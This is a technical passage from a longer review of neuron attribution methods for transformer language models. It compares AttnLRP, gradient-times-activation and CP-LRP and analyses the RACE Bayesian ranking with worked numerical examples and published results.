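GxAct correctly predicts the effect of suppressing one factor here, since setting either $p$ or $q$ to zero removes all 6. This difference between the methods can change a ranking. If the output is $pq + a$ with $a = 4$, AttnLRP ranks $a$ (4) above $p$ (3), although suppressing $p$ reduces the output by 6 and suppressing $a$ reduces it by only 4.

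In attention, each output is a sum over positions of an attention weight times a value vector. AttnLRP uses the epsilon rule to divide the output's relevance among the terms of this sum, then splits each term's relevance equally between the weight and the value. Applying the epsilon rule to both factors without this split would double the total relevance.

AttnLRP does not strictly conserve relevance through the softmax that produces the attention weights. Suppose two positions have scores of 2 and 0, which become weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the weights have relevances of 1 and 0. The first score receives $2 \times (1 - 0.88) = 0.24$, the second receives nothing, and the constant term in the linear approximation of the softmax absorbs the other 0.76. Achtibat and colleagues justify this term by noting that the softmax turns $N$ scores of zero into weights of $1/N$, so part of each weight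 doesn't come from the scores.

Forcing conservation here can produce extremely large relevances. It can assign relevance to a score of zero, and the epsilon rule then divides by a number close to zero at the next step. In Llama 2 7B, two versions that enforced conservation produced relevances as large as $10^{15}$, while those from AttnLRP stayed between −4 and 4.

The softmax rule is the same as GxAct applied to the softmax alone, so it has the same problem with saturation. When an attention weight is close to 1, almost no relevance reaches the attention scores. The value vectors still receive their half of the relevance, so some still passes back through the head.

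CP-LRP, the earlier method from Ali and colleagues, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values. This avoids propagating relevance through the softmax, but a neuron that affects the answer only by changing where later heads attend receives no relevance.

### From the answer's logit to the MLP neurons

To score neurons for an answer, the researcher sets the relevance of the answer's logit to the logit's value and the relevance of every other logit to zero. The epsilon rule divides the answer logit's relevance among the coordinates of the normalised residual stream, and the normalisation rule passes each coordinate's relevance unchanged to the residual stream before normalisation. That stream is a sum, so the epsilon rule divides each coordinate's relevance among its terms, including the contribution $a_k w_k$ of each MLP neuron.

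For the last block, the steps combine into one formula. If $v$ is the answer token's row in the output matrix (including any learned scaling in the normalisation) and $g$ is the fixed normalising factor, neuron $k$ at the final position has a relevance of

$$R_k = \frac{a_k\,(w_k \cdot v)}{g}$$

This is the neuron's direct contribution to the logit with the normalisation frozen.

For example, a stream with two coordinates might be (3, 2) before the last MLP. Neuron A has an activation of 2 and an output vector of (1, 1), so it adds (2, 2). Neuron B has an activation of −1 and an output vector of (−2, 3), so it adds (2, −3). The result is (7, 1), whose root mean square is 5. If the answer's row is (2, 1), the logit is $(14 + 1)/5 = 3$.

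| Part of the stream | Adds | LRP relevance | GxAct | Drop when suppressed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream before the MLP | (3, 2) | 1.6 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Neuron A | (2, 2) | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Neuron B | (2, −3) | 0.2 | −0.46 | −0.09 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 3.0 | 0.00 | |

The relevances add up to the logit. The GxAct scores add up to zero because scaling the whole stream doesn't change the logit. LRP gets the sign of neuron B wrong if the goal is to predict the effect of suppressing it. Neuron B adds a little to the logit directly, but it also lengthens the stream vector, which shrinks everything else after normalisation. LRP misses this second effect because it freezes $g$. The effect is exaggerated in this example because the stream vector points almost exactly along the answer's row.

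The neurons in one layer rarely account for the whole logit. In this example, they receive 1.4 of the total relevance of 3, and the remaining 1.6 goes to the residual stream that bypasses them.

AttnLRP then traces relevance back through the block. In a gated MLP, each neuron's activation is the product of a gate and a linear input, so each factor receives half of the neuron's relevance. The gate's half passes through the Swish unchanged, and the epsilon rule divides both halves among the residual-stream coordinates that feed the neuron. AttnLRP divides the attention module's share among values, queries and keys, some at earlier token positions. A neuron in an earlier block therefore receives relevance from its direct contribution and from every later module that used its output.

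### The same scores from a modified gradient

All of this can run as an ordinary backward pass with a few altered derivatives. Write each unit's relevance as its value times a factor, $R_j = z_j c_j$. Substituting this into the epsilon rule cancels $z_j$ (ignoring $\varepsilon$) and leaves

$$R_i = x_i \sum_j W_{ji}\,c_j$$

The sum is exactly what a backward pass computes at a linear layer, so linear layers need no change. The factor $c$ is a modified gradient that starts at 1 for the answer's logit, and the other rules show how to modify it:

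- At an elementwise function, use $f(x)/x$ in place of the derivative $f'(x)$.
- At a normalisation layer, hold $g(x)$ constant.
- At a product, halve the ordinary gradient.
- At a softmax, use the ordinary gradient.

Multiplying any unit's activation by its modified gradient then gives its relevance. RelP also multiplies activations by a gradient of this kind.

For Swish, the ratio $f(x)/x$ is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$. Swish reaches its minimum near $x = -1.28$, where its derivative is zero but the ratio is 0.22. GxAct therefore gives an earlier neuron no credit for what it contributes through a gate with that input, while AttnLRP gives it some.

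*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach from LRP to AttnLRP and proves that it gives the same scores as the explicit rules. The approach ran 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the explicit rules on BERT-base and about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama 3.2 1B. With it, AttnLRP needs about as much computation as GxAct. LXT, the library released with AttnLRP, has since adopted the approach, and LXT's *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?* derives it for an MLP.

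The example in LXT's *Latent Feature Attribution* starts the backward pass with the value of the logit instead of 1, which multiplies every score by the logit. This doesn't affect the example's figure, because the example rescales each layer before plotting. But averaging the scores from this code over prompts would give more weight to prompts with larger logits.

The choice of attribution target also matters here. Achtibat and colleagues always start from logits, leaving out the final softmax. If the target were the answer's probability, the softmax rule would pass back almost no relevance whenever the model was confident. For that case, they suggest raising the softmax temperature to make the probabilities more even, but they didn't test this.

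### Dependence on how a function is written

LRP can give credit to both neurons in the saturated pair, depending on how the function is written. In the example, $z = \min(1, a_1 + a_2)$ and both activations are 1. If the cap is written as a single elementwise function, it passes its relevance of 1 to the sum, and the epsilon rule gives 0.5 to each neuron.

The same function can also be written as

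$$z = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a_1 - a_2), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$$

Now the ReLU has an input of −1 and an output of 0, so the whole value of $z$ comes from the constant 1, which receives all the relevance, and both neurons score zero. Below the cap, the two forms give the same scores. For example, with activations of 0.4 and 0.4, each neuron receives 0.4 in both forms. The forms differ only in the saturated region, where LRP was supposed to improve on GxAct.

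A method satisfies implementation invariance if it gives the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function. Gradients and IG satisfy it, but LRP doesn't. Earlier work showed this for networks that arrange their ReLUs differently. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the AttnLRP product rule also violates implementation invariance.

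Their example is $y = x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so $y = 24$.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP on $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP on $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| IG from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Drop when one input is removed | 24 | 24 | 24 |

In the first version, $x_3$ receives half of the relevance and the other two inputs share the rest. Moving the brackets gives half to $x_1$ instead.

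Gated MLPs contain a product of this kind. Swish is its input times a sigmoid, so the activation is $a_k = z \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) \cdot u$, where $z$ is the gate's result and $u$ is the linear input's result. AttnLRP treats Swish as one function and divides the relevance equally between $z$ and $u$. If it instead divided the relevance equally among the three factors and passed the sigmoid's share back to $z$, then $z$ would get two thirds and $u$ one third. Neuron $k$'s own score would stay the same, but earlier neurons that mainly affect its gate would rank higher.

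You et al. also tested for this problem in a trained model. They trained a small network with softmax-free attention to classify handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, with 85% accuracy. This kind of attention can compute its output as $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$, where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values. The researchers ran the network in both orders with the same weights. AttnLRP's pixel scores had a correlation of only 0.79 between the two orders, compared with 1 for IG.

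An ordinary transformer has a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this reordering. The experiment shows that the dependence is large enough to matter in a trained network, but it doesn't measure its effect on rankings from a standard model. A researcher who always uses the same library on the same model will get consistent scores, but the split is still partly a convention, and another equally valid way of writing the model could give a different ranking of the neurons.

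### Divergence from leave-one-out

The same study compared LRP with leave-one-out (LOO), which removes one input and measures the change in the output. LOO is the input-level counterpart of suppressing one neuron at a time. In a purely linear network, LRP and LOO give identical scores. In the digit network, the correlation between AttnLRP and LOO was 0.07 or −0.07, depending on the order of multiplication. IG is implementation invariant, but its correlation with LOO was −0.37, so implementation invariance doesn't ensure agreement with LOO.

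You et al. then gave two reasons to expect the softmax to be a second source of error. First, when all the attention scores are equal, the weights are equal by default, and LRP still assigns relevance to them even if removing any one input would change very little. Second, when the scores are large but similar, the weights look nearly equal and the derivatives give little information about the effect of removing one input.

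To test this, they compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which does not propagate relevance through the softmax. They used a 12-layer BERT-base model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of movie reviews from two datasets, SST (short sentences) and IMDB (full reviews). Leave-one-out (LOO) masked one token at a time and measured the change in the logit of the predicted class.

They also removed tokens cumulatively, once from least to most relevant and once from most to least. If the ranking is good, the prediction stays intact through many removals in the first case and breaks down after only a few in the second, so a larger gap between the two results is better.

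| Method | Correlation with LOO, SST | Correlation with LOO, IMDB | Removal gap, SST | Removal gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| IG | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

Skipping the softmax more than doubled the correlation on SST but barely changed it on IMDB. You et al. suggest that tokens in longer reviews are more correlated, which may obscure the difference. On removal tests, CP-LRP is weaker on SST but has the larger gap on IMDB, although they describe it as weaker on these tests in general.

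They also skipped the softmax in only some of the layers. On SST, skipping it in the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly more than skipping it in every layer. Skipping it in the first six raised the correlation only to 0.29. The most useful single layer to skip it in was the tenth, which gave a correlation of 0.32. They conclude that the softmax rule causes most of its damage in the middle and later layers.

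The IMDB results don't fit this conclusion well. Skipping the softmax in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and skipping it in the first seven raised the correlation to 0.30. The softmax rule probably adds error, but which layers it affects seems to depend on the task.

This evidence counts against AttnLRP only to the extent that LOO is the right standard. LOO misses the redundancy in the saturated pair, and its scores for the three-factor product add up to 72 when the output is 24. LOO also did worse than both LRP methods at ranking tokens for cumulative removal on IMDB, with a gap of 3.14, although that test removed blocks of 16 tokens while LOO masked single tokens. A low correlation with LOO therefore shows that AttnLRP estimates the effects of single removals poorly, but AttnLRP can still be useful for choosing a group to remove together.

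The evidence comes from a toy network and one small model, and masking a token may put BERT in a state that never occurred in training. You et al. don't offer a fix, but they suggest applying relevance rules to a whole attention block as one unit, which would remove both the arbitrary order of multiplication and the separate softmax step.

### Absorbed relevance and the choice of rules

Biases absorb relevance, as does the constant in the softmax rule. If two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to a unit and its bias adds 1, the unit's value is 5. A relevance of 5 then splits into 6, −2 and 1, and the bias's share is not passed further back. Achtibat and colleagues treat a bias as an extra unit, so they count this relevance as conserved, but the scores of the remaining units no longer add up to the logit. Arras and colleagues suggest checking the code by setting all biases to zero, after which the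 input scores should add up to the logit. With AttnLRP, the sum would still differ from the logit because of the softmax constant.

Returning absorbed relevance to the inputs also causes problems. Spreading a constant evenly over the inputs can give relevance to an input of zero, which causes the same numerical explosions as before. Leaving the constant out of the division can reverse signs. Suppose an input contributes 1 and the bias is −3, and the unit's value and relevance are both −2. The normal rule gives the input 1 and the bias −3. Without the bias, the input gets −2, as though it had lowered the unit's value.

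The stabilising constant $\varepsilon$ usually absorbs very little. The example code from LXT sets it to $10^{-10}$.

Relevance can also be lost in parts of the model that have no propagation rule. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) criticises earlier LRP methods for ignoring the positional encoding, which represents the order of the tokens, and argues that this breaks conservation and loses information about position. For vision models, *HiLRP* (2026) describes methods that conserve relevance on standard transformers but lose it without warning on other designs, because the normalisation drives it to zero.

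Absorption affects neuron rankings because some neurons lose more relevance than others. A neuron that adds directly to the answer's logit keeps all of its relevance, while one that acts through an attention head with nearly all its weight on one token may lose most of it at the softmax. A low score can therefore mean either that the neuron contributed little or that its relevance was absorbed during the backward pass.

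*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches propagation rules to individual tensor operations, which removes much of the work of writing rules for each model. Its method, DynamicLRP, had a rule for 31,464 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including Llama 3.2 1B. This coverage doesn't show that the rules are correct, and the scores would still depend on which operations the programmer used to write the model.

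Researchers often choose rules by testing them. Achtibat and colleagues use the epsilon rule for all linear layers in language models. For vision transformers, whose scores are noisier, they instead use a rule that gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the output, and they tune its strength with a grid search. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) also selects rules separately for each architecture, by masking genes in order of relevance and measuring the effect. It selects the AttnLRP rules for a model based on Pythia but not for one based on Gemma 2.

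In one of the single-cell models, however, replacing AttnLRP with a rule that holds the attention weights constant hardly changed the ranking of genes. The rank correlation was 0.999 for scores from the same cell and 0.946 over all cells. The effect of the choice of rules can therefore vary widely between models.

### Tests on input tokens

Nearly all the quantitative evidence for AttnLRP concerns input tokens. In the original tests, Achtibat and colleagues replaced Llama 2 7B's input tokens with zeros in order of relevance and measured the removal gap. On Wikipedia text, AttnLRP scored 10.93, CP-LRP 7.85, IG 4.05 and Gradient×Input 0.18. Gradient×Input is GxAct applied to the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens.

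The improvement over CP-LRP came partly from the attention rules, which alone raised the score from 7.85 to 9.49. The rest came from halving the relevance at the gated MLP's product, where the CP-LRP baseline had treated the gate as a constant. Mixtral 8x7B has a softmax that routes each token to different MLPs. In that model, the top-ranked token belonged to the correct answer in a passage 50% of the time with CP-LRP and 96% with AttnLRP, and the largest gains came from the rules for attention and for the routing step. In Flan-T5-XL, which according to the paper has neither gated MLPs nor routing, the two methods were nearly equal at 91% and 94%.

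Arras and colleagues (2025) ran a different test, on subject–verb agreement in about 29,000 natural sentences. They attributed the margin between the correct and incorrect verb forms, for which a good method should give the subject high relevance. The table shows how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject. ALTI-Logit, an alternative method, adds up contributions to the logit but doesn't trace them back through MLPs.

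| Model | Gradient×Input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.2% | 68.8% | 77.5% | – | 8.0% |
| GPT-2 small | 26.2% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 86.7% | 27.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 32.1% | 82.3% | 77.9% | 88.5% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36.5% | 69.0% | 88.4% | 69.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37.7% | 74.7% | 88.5% | 61.4% | 24.1% |

AttnLRP was clearly the best method on Llama but ranked behind CP-LRP and ALTI-Logit on both GPT-2 models. Arras and colleagues couldn't explain the difference, since the architectures are similar in most respects. On BERT-base, the size of the plain gradient did as well as AttnLRP, at 77.5%, but on Llama 3.2 1B it scored only 28.3%.

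The signs of the scores were less informative. In another of their measures, a token is correct if it is in the subject and has positive relevance, or is outside the subject and has zero or negative relevance. AttnLRP scored 38% on Llama 3.2 1B, below the 50% expected from random scores. Arras and colleagues attribute this result to the measure, because words outside the subject can also support the right verb form. Their explanation is reasonable, but the signs remain untested, and researchers rely on them when they set negative scores to zero before ranking neurons.

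The test also assumes that the model used the subject to find the verb form. This is plausible because Arras and colleagues scored only correct predictions, but a model could rely on other words with the same grammatical number. They also found that an earlier version of the benchmark had marked the wrong subject in some sentences. Correcting these labels raised one accuracy measure for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81.

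On BERT, AttnLRP was better than CP-LRP at finding subjects in one study, while CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out on sentiment in the other. The two studies differ in task, target and measure, so both results can be correct. *HiLRP* reports similar inconsistency in vision. Across 10 architectures and 14 methods, no earlier method was reliable on every family of vision transformers, and one popular measure of faithfulness couldn't be distinguished from noise.

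LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers* lists known problems by model family. It warns that attribution for Qwen 3 is skewed toward the first token, and it recommends comparing two possible answers for GPT-2. The Qwen warning matters because Wang and colleagues work with Qwen3-4B and use AttnLRP as a baseline for RACE. The skew may have little effect on neurons at later positions, but anyone comparing the two methods on this model should check for it.

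### From tokens to neurons

Arras and colleagues tested relevance scores on tokens because it is easy to define which tokens should score highest. A grammarian can mark the subject of a sentence, but nobody knows in advance which of the 352,256 neurons in Llama-7B should score highest. Because LRP was more accurate than gradient-based scores for tokens, Arras and colleagues expect it to be better at locating components inside the model too, but they didn't test this.

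The inference is weak because very different neuron scores can produce the same token scores. Suppose two neurons depend only on the word "dogs". If one method gives them relevances of 3 and 1 and another gives them 1 and 3, "dogs" receives 4 in both cases. A test of token scores can't distinguish the methods, although they rank the neurons in opposite orders.

Adding scores also hides errors. A token's score is the sum over thousands of embedding coordinates, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. A ranking of neurons uses each neuron's score separately, so errors in those scores don't cancel.

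Removing a token also differs from suppressing a neuron. If the word "dogs" is removed, every later computation loses that information. If a researcher suppresses one neuron that responds to the word, other neurons and the residual stream still carry the information, and backup components may compensate for the loss. A score can therefore predict the effect of removing a token well but predict the effect of suppressing a neuron badly.

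A method's failure on input tokens doesn't show that it fails on neurons either. Relevance passes through every layer to reach the input, so errors in the softmax and product rules can build up. A neuron in the last MLP receives its relevance before any of those rules apply, and its score is its direct contribution with the normalisation frozen. AttnLRP and CP-LRP therefore give it the same score. The choice between them matters more for neurons in early layers, whose scores depend on more of the rules.

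Achtibat and colleagues offer one demonstration with neurons, in Phi-1.5, a small language model. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which the model continues with "Arctic", a neuron in layer 17 stood out in the AttnLRP ranking. Its output vector promotes words about cold places, and the texts that activate it most are about low temperatures. When the researchers suppressed this neuron and strongly amplified another that promotes words about sweets, the model answered that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store".

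The demonstration shows that AttnLRP can find a neuron with a sensible role, but it involves only a handful of neurons and doesn't compare AttnLRP with GxAct or any other ranking. It also combines two changes, suppressing one neuron and strongly amplifying another that promotes words about sweets. The amplification alone could produce an answer about sweets, even if the suppressed neuron had not mattered for "Arctic".

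## Activation-based and Bayesian rankings

Unlike GxAct and AttnLRP, some methods rank neurons without choosing an answer token, using only values from the model's ordinary forward pass. The simplest use activation statistics. RACE, from Wang and colleagues, also uses the direction of each neuron's output and a Bayesian posterior that lowers the rank of neurons whose average contribution is uncertain.

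### Scores from activations alone

Mean activation is the average of $a_k$ over $n$ observations, each of which is one token position in one prompt. Some researchers average the absolute value instead, so that large negative activations count too. Activation frequency is the share of observations on which $a_k$ is above zero. A third score multiplies the size of the activation by the length of the output vector, which gives the length of the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream:

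$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_t |a_k^{(t)}|\,\lVert w_k\rVert$$

The table shows three invented neurons on four observations. The answer token's row in the output matrix is (1, 0).

| Neuron | Activations | Output vector | Mean activation | Frequency | Mean length added | Mean direct effect on the answer's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 9, 0, 0, 3 | (0, 0.5) | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 0 |
| E | 1, 1, 1, 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.6 |
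| F | 2, 2, 0, 2 | (−3, 4) | 1.5 | 75% | 7.5 | −4.5 |

Neuron D has the highest mean activation, E the highest frequency and F the greatest length, but only E raises the answer's logit. D's output vector is perpendicular to the answer's row, so D has no direct effect on the logit however strongly it activates, and F lowers the logit. None of the three scores measures whether a neuron's output affects the answer, directly or through later layers.

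Mean activation and frequency also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale and sign. In a gated MLP, doubling the linear-input vector $u_k$ and halving the output vector $w_k$ leaves the model's output unchanged but doubles the neuron's mean activation. Reversing the signs of both vectors also leaves the output unchanged, but a neuron that was positive on 10% of observations is now positive on up to 90%. Counting how often the gate's result is positive avoids the sign problem. The length score avoids both problems. GxAct does too, because multiplying the activation by any factor divides the derivative by the same factor.

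Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) give further reasons to distrust high activations in *From Heads to Neurons*. A strongly active neuron may respond to many unrelated things, inhibit the answer, or write information that later attention heads ignore. Wang et al. tested several rankings in two models that process images as well as text. For each ranking, they suppressed the top 1% of MLP neurons and measured the relative drop in accuracy on questions about images.

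| Ranking | Uses the answer | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | No | 0.85% | 2.45% |
| Entropy of activation frequency | No | 3.20% | −2.36% |
| Activation frequency | No | 11.33% | 5.00% |
| Mean activation | No | 6.82% | 22.05% |
| Direct logit attribution | Yes | 7.40% | 9.80% |
| QRNCA, a gradient-based method | Yes | 20.80% | 24.50% |
| HONES, their own method | Yes | 27.30% | 36.50% |

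The entropy score measures how evenly a neuron's activation frequency is spread across domains. Direct logit attribution multiplies the neuron's activation by the dot product of its output vector and the answer token's row in the unembedding matrix. HONES starts from a similar product, then measures how much that product falls when researchers disturb the attention heads that matter most for the task.

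Mean activation and frequency both found neurons that mattered more than random ones, but which did better depended on the model. Direct logit attribution did not clearly improve on them, even though it also accounts for a neuron's output direction. The gradient-based method, which also counts effects through later layers, did much better in LLaVA and slightly better than mean activation in Qwen. So measuring a neuron's direct alignment with the answer seems to be a poor substitute for tracing its effect through the network.

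These figures need some caution because Wang, Hu and Jiang report identical results for two models on another task, reading text in images. The drops they list for the three activation-based rankings are 10.40%, 15.50% and −1.87% in both LLaVA and Qwen. This looks like a copying error, and it makes comparisons on that task unreliable.

### Alignment with the module's own update

RACE replaces the raw activation with a measure of how much the neuron contributed to its own module's update. Wang and colleagues call this step residual-direction alignment. For an MLP update $F = \sum_k a_k w_k$, they compute the update's direction and project each neuron's output onto it:

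$$\hat d = \frac{F}{\lVert F\rVert + \varepsilon}, \qquad e_k = a_k\,(w_k\cdot\hat d)$$

As before, $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The result $e_k$ is the evidence for neuron $k$ on one observation. It is positive if the neuron's output points the same way as the whole update and negative if the output points against the update. The same formulas apply to attention neurons.

The evidence adds up to the length of the update. Ignoring $\varepsilon$,

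$$\sum_k e_k = F\cdot\hat d = \frac{\lVert F\rVert^2}{\lVert F\rVert} = \lVert F\rVert$$

Each neuron's output also has a part perpendicular to $\hat d$. These parts cancel when the module adds up its neurons, so RACE leaves them out. A neuron can therefore have a large activation but almost no evidence if other neurons cancel most of its output.

In the AttnLRP example, neuron A adds (2, 2) and neuron B adds (2, −3), so the update is (4, −1), with a length of 4.12. The evidence is $6/4.12 = 1.46$ for A and $11/4.12 = 2.67$ for B, which add up to the update's length, apart from rounding.

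Wang and colleagues also prove that $e_k$ is the rate at which the update's length changes as neuron $k$'s contribution is scaled. The evidence is therefore a GxAct score whose attribution target is the length of the module's update instead of the answer's logit. It needs no backward pass because the derivative has a simple formula. Like other GxAct scores, it is only a linear estimate. Suppressing neuron B shortens the update from 4.12 to 2.83, a drop of 1.29, while its evidence is 2.67. Because length is a convex function of each activation, the evidence is never smaller than the true drop.

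The evidence is also closer to an activation-based score than it looks. The direction $\hat d$ depends on the neuron that RACE is scoring, as we can see by splitting the formula into two terms:

$$e_k = \frac{\lVert a_k w_k\rVert^2 + a_k w_k\cdot\sum_{i\neq k} a_i w_i}{\lVert F\rVert}$$

The first term is the squared length of the neuron's own output, which is never negative. If all the neurons' outputs were perpendicular, the second term would be zero and RACE would rank the neurons on that observation by activation times output-vector length. Real outputs aren't all perpendicular (Qwen3-4B has 9,728 MLP neurons per layer but only 2,560 dimensions), so the second term matters too. But the first term still raises the score of a neuron that adds a long vector, whether or not the other neurons' outputs point in the same direction.

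### From the evidence to a lower bound

Wang and colleagues look for neurons with a consistent role in a whole domain, such as Python programming. They define a consistent role as evidence with a large positive mean and a small variance across observations. Averaging the evidence would discard the variance.

Ignoring the spread in a neuron's scores matters less for other purposes. If the goal is to explain particular answers, a neuron that matters greatly for a few of them should rank near the top for those prompts. The plain mean is also the right estimate of a neuron's average contribution. It works poorly only when the researcher cares about consistency or has too little data to estimate the mean well.

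RACE treats the observations $e_k^{(t)}$ as draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$. The prior is a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution:

$$\sigma_k^2 \sim \text{Inv-Gamma}(\alpha_0, \beta_0), \qquad \mu_k \mid \sigma_k^2 \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\mu_0,\ \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\lambda_0}\right)$$

The default values are $\mu_0 = 0$ and $\lambda_0 = \alpha_0 = \beta_0 = 1$. With $\lambda_0 = 1$, the prior mean of zero has the weight of one extra observation. Wang and colleagues chose this prior because the posterior belongs to the same family, so updating it takes only arithmetic. For each neuron they need the average evidence $\bar e_k$ and the sum of squared deviations from it, $SS_k$:

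$$\lambda_n = \lambda_0 + n, \qquad \alpha_n = \alpha_0 + \frac{n}{2}, \qquad \mu_{n,k} = \frac{\lambda_0\mu_0 + n\bar e_k}{\lambda_n}$$

$$\beta_{n,k} = \beta_0 + \frac{SS_k}{2} + \frac{\lambda_0 n(\bar e_k - \mu_0)^2}{2\lambda_n}$$

After averaging over the unknown variance, the posterior for the mean is a Student's t distribution with $2\alpha_n$ degrees of freedom, centred on $\mu_{n,k}$, with scale

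$$s_k = \sqrt{\frac{\beta_{n,k}}{\alpha_n\lambda_n}}$$

The RACE score is the lower end of a one-sided credible interval for the mean, with negative values set to zero:

$$\text{score}_k = \max\big(0,\ \mu_{n,k} - t_{1-\gamma,\,2\alpha_n}\,s_k\big)$$

Here $t_{1-\gamma,\,2\alpha_n}$ is a quantile of the t distribution. Under the model, the default $\gamma = 0.05$ gives the true mean a 95% probability of lying above the bound.

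Suppose that over 100 observations, neuron S's evidence alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, while neuron U's alternates between −1.5 and 2.5. Both average 0.5, so ranking by the plain mean ties them. The squared deviations add up to 1 for S and 400 for U. For both neurons, $\lambda_n = 101$, $\alpha_n = 51$ and the quantile is 1.66.

| Quantity | Neuron S | Neuron U |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean $\mu_n$ | 0.495 | 0.495 |
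| $\beta_n$ | 1.62 | 201.12 |
| Scale $s$ | 0.018 | 0.198 |
| Amount subtracted | 0.029 | 0.328 |
| Score | 0.47 | 0.17 |

RACE ranks S well above U. For U to catch up, its average evidence would have to rise to about 0.80.

The prior mean has no effect on the order. Every neuron has the same number of observations, so with $\mu_0 = 0$ the formula multiplies every average by the same factor, $n/(n+1)$. Any difference between RACE and a ranking by the plain mean comes from the amount subtracted for uncertainty.

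A researcher could instead compute the posterior from GxAct or AttnLRP scores, one per observation, and rank neurons by the same lower bound. When Wang and colleagues use these methods as baselines for RACE, they average the clipped scores, so each baseline differs from RACE in both the evidence and the way of combining it. For RACE's own evidence, they test the way of combining separately by also ranking neurons on the plain average.

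### Filtering against general text

Wang and colleagues exclude neurons that also rank high on WikiText-2, which they call reference-set filtering. In each layer and module, they put the top neurons from the WikiText-2 ranking on an exclusion list. They then go down the target ranking, skipping neurons on the list, until they have selected enough.

Suppose the target ranking starts with neurons 7, 3, 9, 4 and 1, and the exclusion list contains 3, 4 and 8. A researcher who wants three neurons gets 7, 9 and 1. The filter works with any scoring method, and Wang and colleagues apply it to GxAct and AttnLRP too.

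Because the filter uses a rank cut-off, it ignores the size of the difference between the two domains. It excludes a neuron that scores high on general text even if the neuron scores ten times higher on code, and keeps one that falls just below the general-text cut-off even if it scores no higher on code. Subtracting one domain's average score from the other's would account for the size of the difference, but the scores would first need a common scale.

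The reference text also determines which neurons count as "general". Wang and colleagues score code on tokens that the model generates, but WikiText-2 on existing text that the model only reads. The filter may therefore keep neurons that help generate any answer in a chat format, or that help with reasoning in both code and mathematics, because Wikipedia articles contain little of either. Replacing WikiText-2 with a sample of web pages barely changed their results, but web pages are also existing text, so this doesn't rule out that possibility.

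Filtering affects attention more than MLPs. Wang and colleagues compared the top 1% of neurons in each layer for code, mathematics and WikiText-2, and found that neurons common to all three lists made up 26.4% of the listed neurons in attention modules but 8.5% in MLPs. They suggest that, because many domains use the same attention channels, the filter removes much of what makes attention useful for the target task.

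### The missing answer token

The evidence depends only on the module's update, so RACE gives the same scores whether the answer is right, wrong or irrelevant to the neuron. In the two-neuron example, RACE ranks B above A because B has more evidence (2.67 against 1.46). But with the answer's row from the AttnLRP example, suppressing A lowers the answer's logit by 0.50, while suppressing B raises it by 0.09.

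Wang and colleagues considered the obvious alternative, which is to project each neuron's output onto the answer's row instead of the module's update. They give four reasons for rejecting it:

- Layers do different work. An early neuron may build up information about grammar or meaning that later layers turn into the answer, so its output need not resemble the answer yet.
- The output matrix is designed to read the final layer. Applied to earlier layers it is often unreliable, and other researchers have had to train a separate translation for each layer.
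- Later layers can erase what earlier ones wrote. In a small model called GELU-4L, later components remove vectors that earlier attention heads added, so a projection onto the answer gives credit for contributions that never reach the output.
- Late layers are closer to the output, so neurons there would dominate the ranking.

They argue that a ranking should first measure the neuron's role in its own layer, and that suppressing the neuron can then test whether this role affects the model's behaviour.

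The first three arguments are good reasons not to use a direct projection, and the weak results for direct logit attribution in the image models are consistent with them. These arguments don't apply to GxAct or AttnLRP, which trace a neuron's effect through the later layers and so account for transformation and erasure. Those methods have other problems, such as saturation, and take far more computation than a direct projection.

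The fourth argument doesn't favour RACE either, because RACE scores also rise with depth. Wang and colleagues select the same number of neurons from every layer when they use RACE, but this would work equally well with a projection onto the answer.

A module's update can also be large for reasons unrelated to the answer. A layer might add nearly the same vector at every token, or remove information that is no longer used. The neurons responsible would have high, steady evidence. Reference-set filtering should remove neurons that do this on all text, but not those that do it only in the target domain. RACE's scores therefore give a list of candidates whose importance for the answer still needs to be tested.

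### How much the bound penalises instability

The RACE bound concerns uncertainty about the mean, which is different from the variability of the neuron. With more data, the mean of even a very erratic neuron becomes known precisely. The bound is approximately

$$\bar e_k - 1.645\,\frac{\hat\sigma_k}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\hat\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the evidence. Wang and colleagues use 98,560 observations for code and 705,426 for mathematics. They don't calculate what this does to the penalty, but their formulas make it easy to do. The table gives the scores of neurons S and U if each keeps the same pattern over more observations.

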